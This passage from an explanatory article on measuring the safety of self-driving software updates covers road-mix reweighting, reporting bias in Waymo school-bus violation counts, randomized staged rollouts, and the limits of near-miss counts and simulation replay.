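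Such limits are sensible, but they can lower the collision rate of an unchanged policy. Suppose a policy has 10 collisions per million miles on fast roads and 1 on slow roads. If the share of miles driven on fast roads falls from 30% to 10%, the policy's overall rate falls from 3.7 to 1.9 per million miles, even though it drives exactly as before. To remove this effect, a tester can reweight both versions' rates to the same mix of roads, as with the mix of manoeuvres in the first section.

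The number of reported violations can change even faster than the cars' driving. Austin's school bus drivers had not told the district about any Waymo violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found them when it reviewed its camera footage after an incident in Atlanta made the news. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras, so its count is fairly dependable. In a district that relied on complaints, the same news could have raised the count from zero even if the cars drove no differently.

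A staged installation can solve most of these problems if the company chooses at random which cars to update first. Cars with the old and new software then drive in the same city during the same weeks, so season, routes and publicity affect both groups alike. A company can use this method for routine releases, such as Waymo's in August 2025, which took about a month to reach most of its cars. Waymo could have noticed if the updated cars were passing stopped school buses more often than the others, and found the fault before the release spread. A company shouldn't use the method when the update fixes a known dangerous fault, because half the fleet would keep the fault during the comparison.

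### Near misses in place of collisions

Because collisions are so rare, testers often count near misses, which give them far more data. These counts work well as a warning, and an increase is a good reason to investigate. Waymo's first known case of the school-bus fault, on 22 September 2025, involved neither a collision nor a citation. The company found it by monitoring its cars.

It is riskier to take a decrease as proof of fewer collisions:

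collisions = dangerous encounters × share of them that end in a collision

An update can reduce dangerous encounters and still increase expected collisions. Suppose that it cuts dangerous encounters from 1,000 to 500 over the same mileage. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 0.56, so the reduction looks certain. But if the share of encounters that end in a collision rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, expected collisions rise from 2 to 2.5. This could happen if the new software prevented many mild encounters but handled the severe ones worse.

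The share can also be extremely small. NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Even if those were all the illegal passes in the country, only about one in 1,900 would kill a child. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to the number of deaths, which depends much more on whether a child is in the road and whether the driver reacts.

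Wider gaps in ordinary driving do not guarantee fewer collisions either. Kuutti and colleagues' imitation policy kept a larger minimum gap than the policy it was compared with, but crashed far more often under deliberate attack. Ordinary traffic lacks such attacks, so the result does not show how often near misses there give a misleading picture of safety.

To find out from road data whether an update has doubled the share of encounters that end in a collision, a tester needs roughly as many collisions as to compare collision rates. In simulation, the tester can instead replay each recorded near miss from both versions many times, with small changes in the other road user's timing, and estimate how often it would have ended in a collision and how severe the impact would have been. Adding up these probabilities for each version, per mile driven, gives more weight to an encounter that nearly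 killed someone than to a harmless one. The result still depends on how realistically the simulated road users react.
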